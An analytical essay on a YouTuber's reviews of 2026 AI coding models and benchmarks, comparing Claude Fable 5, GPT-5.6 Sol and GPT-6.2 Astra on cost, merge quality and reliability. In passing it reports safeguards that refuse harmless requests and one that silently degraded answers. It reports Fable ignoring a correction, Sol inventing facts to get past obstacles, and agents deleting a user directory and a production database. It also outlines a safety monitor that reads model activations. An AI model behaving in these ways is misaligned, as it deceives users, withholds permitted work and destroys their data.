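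The check becomes circular if he stops at the first step, because someone who rejects every benchmark that contradicts their experience and cites the rest as confirmation learns nothing from any of them. In June 2026 Browne reportedly dismissed leads held by Gemini and xAI's Grok as the product of useless benchmarks. Matthew Berman, another YouTuber who covers AI, replied by bringing up Gemini 2.5 Pro. No first-hand copy of the exchange was available, so it is unclear whether Browne gave any reason beyond his own impression of the models.

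Dan Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* shows how little such impressions can settle. Like Browne, Luu is an experienced programmer who asked whether DeepSWE's ranking matched his own use of the models, and he concluded that it did not. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 67% to 54% at the settings he compared, but neither he nor anyone whose judgement he trusts had experienced this in general use.

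The gap is unlikely to be luck. By Luu's count, GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks and Opus on 22, with 34 ties. If the models were equally good at this kind of task, a split that uneven would happen only about once in 10,000 times. Luu objects that the tasks are unlike his work. The models differed on only four tasks in Rust, the one language in the set that he often uses agents for, and only one of those four resembled anything he had done in the past year. Browne comes from web development, and by his account about 30% of DeepSWE is in TypeScript, the language he is best known for, so the benchmark could match his work even if it doesn't match Luu's.

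By Browne's check, DeepSWE's results are now open to question too. In May he thought it absurd that SWE-Bench Pro placed Gemini 3.5 Flash near GPT-5.5. In September, Datacurve's own tests gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% on DeepSWE and GPT-6 Astra 74.1%. Google's cheaper model may really have caught up on these tasks, or it may have been trained on similar ones. Testing both models on new tasks of the same kind, which neither could have seen, would help show which explanation is right.

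## Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and the gains he accepts

Eleven days after attacking coding benchmarks, Browne published a very favourable video review of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. He had used the model for about a day, getting through $2,000 to $3,000 worth of tokens. According to YouTube Summaries' *Living with Fable 5* (2026), a machine-made summary of the video, he judged it by a wide margin the best coding model ever released. He also found it extremely expensive and thought its safeguards sometimes made it worse.

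He had tried Fable on real projects. It moved an app from 2021 onto newer software in a 15,000-line change, which worked after he sent back screenshots of errors about four times. A fuller overhaul nearly worked but broke core features. During a check of his test and live systems, Fable kept trying to fix something that was not a bug, even after he told it so.

The benchmarks he discussed give weaker support for such a wide lead. Fable beat GPT-5.5 by 80% to 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, which he distrusts. The 82.6% for GPT-5.5 reported elsewhere presumably comes from a different set-up. On DeepSWE, which he trusts, the two roughly tied. The best evidence for his view was Frontier Code, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that tries to measure whether a project would merge a change. Fable scored 30% on its "diamond" tier, against 13% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. But Browne noticed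 that Fable's Frontier Code scores rose and fell erratically between reasoning settings, which suggests a lot of noise.

His verdict therefore rested mainly on one day's use. Willison, who had no early access, came to a similar view after about five and a half hours. He thought Fable was slow and expensive, but had trouble finding tasks it couldn't do.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 is for approved customers, while most people get Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards. YouTube Summaries' *Debunking the Fable 5 misconceptions* gives Browne's account of how the safeguards work. A check that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity, and if it detects a sensitive subject such as hacking, a second check that uses more compute examines the request. Anthropic may then pass the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker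 model.

Browne pointed out that Fable scored about 20 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, because it refused some of the problems. If refusals explain the whole drop, Fable must have refused at least a fifth of the tasks, since it can lose at most one task per refusal. Ordinary users should see far fewer refusals. Anthropic had said that under 5% of work falls back to Opus, and Artificial Analysis measured 8%. Browne got about one refusal in Claude Code on his first day. The Mythos score is therefore a fair guide to Fable for someone building websites, but a poor one for a security researcher.

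The safeguards also caught harmless requests. The developer Addy Osmani described a question about someone's favourite lobe-finned fish that they sent to Opus, apparently because it involved biology. According to YouTube Summaries' *Fable 5's invisible sabotage and the trust it broke*, Browne's most serious complaint was about a safeguard that lowered the quality of some answers without telling the user. Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback to Opus after a public backlash.

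### Criticising the company and praising the model

The US government restricted Fable on 12 June over security concerns, and Anthropic withdrew it until around the start of July. When it returned, a rumour spread that Anthropic had weakened it. In a post on X on 2 July, Browne called himself Anthropic's "#1 hater" and wrote, "The model is good."

In the video that followed, he said he had worked for a day and a half without a fallback on normal tasks, though one had occurred while he was setting up an Android phone. This is good evidence that his requests were reaching Fable, but weaker evidence that Fable was as capable as before. He could have tested that by repeating his June tasks. He also dismissed a viral benchmark that seemed to show a decline, partly because it ranked several plainly weaker models above Opus 4.8.

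Around the same time, he panned another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5. YouTube Summaries' *Sonnet 5* describes a test in which he asked several models to build a fishing-themed web game. Opus 4.8 made an enjoyable one in about 26 minutes, while Sonnet took over two hours and produced a buggy mess. Anthropic advertised Sonnet as cheaper, but it used so many tokens that Artificial Analysis spent about $6,000 testing it, more than it had spent on Fable. So Browne seems to judge each Anthropic model individually, not just by his opinion of the company.

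Praise from a self-described hater is more persuasive than praise from a fan, so a reviewer has a reason to use the label. Browne also stood to gain from Fable's return. He had worried that export rules would stop services like his own T3 Chat from offering it.

### Fable 5 against GPT-5.6

By 18 July Browne was using Fable alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model he had tried before its release. On Cursor's benchmark, Fable scored 70% at about $17 a task and Sol 67% at about $5. YouTube Summaries' *Fable 5 vs GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that he found them completely different in use despite the similar scores.

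| What he looks for | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Changes he can merge | Short, tidy changes, which he merges far more often | More pull requests, but usually 1.5 times as much code as needed, and sometimes 3 times |
| Cost | About $4,500 of use in 15 days | About $1,500 for similar work |
| Speed | Slower, at about 33,000 tokens a task | Faster, at about 10,000 to 15,000 tokens a task |
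| Long unattended runs | Sometimes gives up early or goes off on a tangent | Keeps working until it has finished every item |
| Following instructions | Grasps what he means from a few sentences, but can lose details | Follows the wording exactly, sometimes with destructive results |
| Judging its own work | Admits when it doesn't know something, but rarely criticises its own output | Invents facts to get past an obstacle, but is surprisingly self-critical |

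He chose Fable for hard or unusual problems, visual design, simplifying code, and any change he really wanted to merge. He used Sol for quick fixes, multi-day runs, and tasks that involved operating a computer. He often had Fable plan the work and hand parts of it to Sol. If forced to pick one for daily coding, he would take Fable, but he said he would miss Sol more because his human engineers could already do the work Fable does best.

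Whether someone can merge the change is probably his best criterion, because a merged change has passed a review that looks at more than whether the code runs. But his comparison isn't fair, because he gave Fable the changes he most wanted to merge and Sol much of the exploratory work. Fable would have had more merges even if the two were equally good. The summary also gives no counts. It includes one comparison, presumably an extreme case or a joke, in which Fable writes about 100 lines where Sol writes 10,000. That is hard to reconcile with Sol writing up to three times too much.

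His figures on cost are firmer. The Cursor result used Fable's maximum reasoning setting, which Browne tells people never to use because it costs far more and adds almost nothing. But his own spending, excluding one large experiment, also came to about three times as much for Fable. In his description of a July video, reproduced on Video Highlight's *A proper guide to Fable 5*, he says he cut the cost of a five-and-a-half-hour run "from thousands of dollars down to ~$150" by having Fable direct cheaper models. The $150 is roughly a measured figure, but the thousands are an estimate of what he would otherwise have spent.

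In June he had advised programmers that spending $200 on ten pull requests and merging three is better than spending $1,000 on one they can't merge. That is about $67 per merged change, not counting the time someone spends reading the seven rejects. The strategy could easily add to the burden on reviewers that he had acknowledged in May.

Sol's persistence could also be dangerous. Browne described a run by Shumer, an early GPT-5 tester, in which Sol deleted his user directory. Another user lost a production database. For unattended work, even rare losses like these could easily outweigh a saving of $12 a task.

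Other developers were also dividing work between models. Willison (2026) quoted the writer Drew Breunig, who called Fable "incredible" but so expensive that people "started to think about what work went where". Browne's advice on subscriptions needs more caution. He recommended starting with OpenAI's, partly because customers could use it in any coding tool, whereas Anthropic largely tied its subscriptions to Claude Code. This flexibility is a real advantage for customers, but it also benefits Browne because he makes one of those tools.

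### Running models at home

Browne also likes open-weight models, a cheaper class whose trained parameters anyone can download. But YouTube Summaries' *Open weight is great, local models are overrated* sets out his July argument that people confuse being able to download a good model with being able to run it. His main example was GLM-5.2, which he thought nearly as good as recent versions of Opus. Even a compressed copy takes up about 200 gigabytes, and a model has to fit in a graphics card's own memory to run quickly. A top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes and sold for around $4,300, so just holding the compressed copy would take seven cards, at a cost of about $30,000.

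Browne also runs up to 40 agents at once, and a machine that can serve one may not be able to serve ten. Renting avoids that problem. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so they compete on price and speed, which Browne thinks is the main benefit of open weights.

A rented model's price per token can still be a poor guide to the cost of using it. GLM-5.2 cost $3 per million output tokens and Opus 4.8 cost $25, but a DeepSWE run cost about $4 with GLM and $8 with Opus. If output tokens made up most of both bills, GLM used about four times as many as Opus.

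The best objection is that many jobs don't need a top model. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he had used the small model Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for a month and a half, on either a Mac or an RTX 5090. He used it for "small mundane" tasks and called it "definitely a helpful tool". Alex Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, also argues that comparison with a top model is the wrong test. These accounts don't refute Browne's narrower claim, but they count against his reported view that the models people actually run at home barely function.

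Browne admits that renting a model means giving up privacy, and in June he complained that Anthropic's policy of keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days ruled out some legal and business uses. Fable's withdrawal in June also showed that a hosted model can disappear overnight, while a downloaded one stays on its owner's machine. Browne's business sells access to hosted models, so he has a commercial reason to prefer renting, but his arithmetic about memory doesn't depend on that reason.

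### Release rumours and GPT-6.2 Astra

Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums*, from August 2026, described how rumours of new models spread on X. A leaker posts a clue, a larger account repeats it, and then an AI writer, investor or chief executive, such as "Theo - t3.gg", might add speculation. The article gives no example of Browne doing this, so it is weak evidence of how he behaves. He did speculate in his July comparison that a coming Opus 5 would be smaller and cheaper than Fable and would replace it in subscriptions. Guesses like this can help people decide what to buy, but they also add to the excitement that he criticises laboratories for encouraging.

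In November, just after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Browne predicted how the hype would develop. He expected excitement over flashy demonstrations on the first day, complaints about wasted tokens on the second, rumours by the fifth that OpenAI had weakened the model, and general neglect by the fourteenth. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called it "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". Browne's first prediction was wrong, because early testers, including Browne himself, attacked the model on launch day. He considered it OpenAI's worst model release ever, according to *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. His predictions about the later mood were closer. Ten days after the launch, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback was negative.

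Browne granted that Astra was excellent at reviewing code, 3D work and operating a computer, and that its code had improved. His harshest criticism concerned a project to rewrite TypeScript in the language Rust. Astra worked on it for seven days without making any improvements. It focused too much on his prompt's request to make the program smaller, and made the compiler 56% slower. When he told it to work on speed instead, it changed nothing for four days. He said Claude Opus had done the job in under two weeks, after OpenAI's models had used over $300,000 in tokens without real progress.

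This complicates his praise of GPT-5.6 for long runs. The large experiment he left out of his July spending was also a rewrite of TypeScript code in Rust, and Sol had used about $4,000 on it. If it was the same project, Sol had kept running without getting much done.

Astra scored very well on benchmarks and was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the puzzle benchmark. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) reported that it scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's general index at about $4 a task, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 at $26.54. 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026) called the early reviews somewhat unfair, but noted that Astra had made no gain over its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents. OpenAI's Sam Altman partly conceded the criticism, writing that the company had more work to do on making its models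 "nice to work with".

### Measures of practical work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model Browne disliked.

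These results support his view that models with similar scores can differ greatly in usefulness. Opus 5.5 was only six points behind Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index, but it matched professionals about half as often. The results also suggest that the gap between scores and usefulness is closing fast, since the best agent's success rate rose from one project in 40 to two in five. It still fell short of the professional on most projects, including in some kinds of work that have little to do with programming.

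METR, which tests AI capabilities, measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, by how long they would take a skilled person. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. That supports Browne's advice to give models much bigger jobs. But programmers can't leave every such job unattended, because at that length the model still fails half the time. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, whereas Browne has to decide whether to merge the code and maintain it. METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though.
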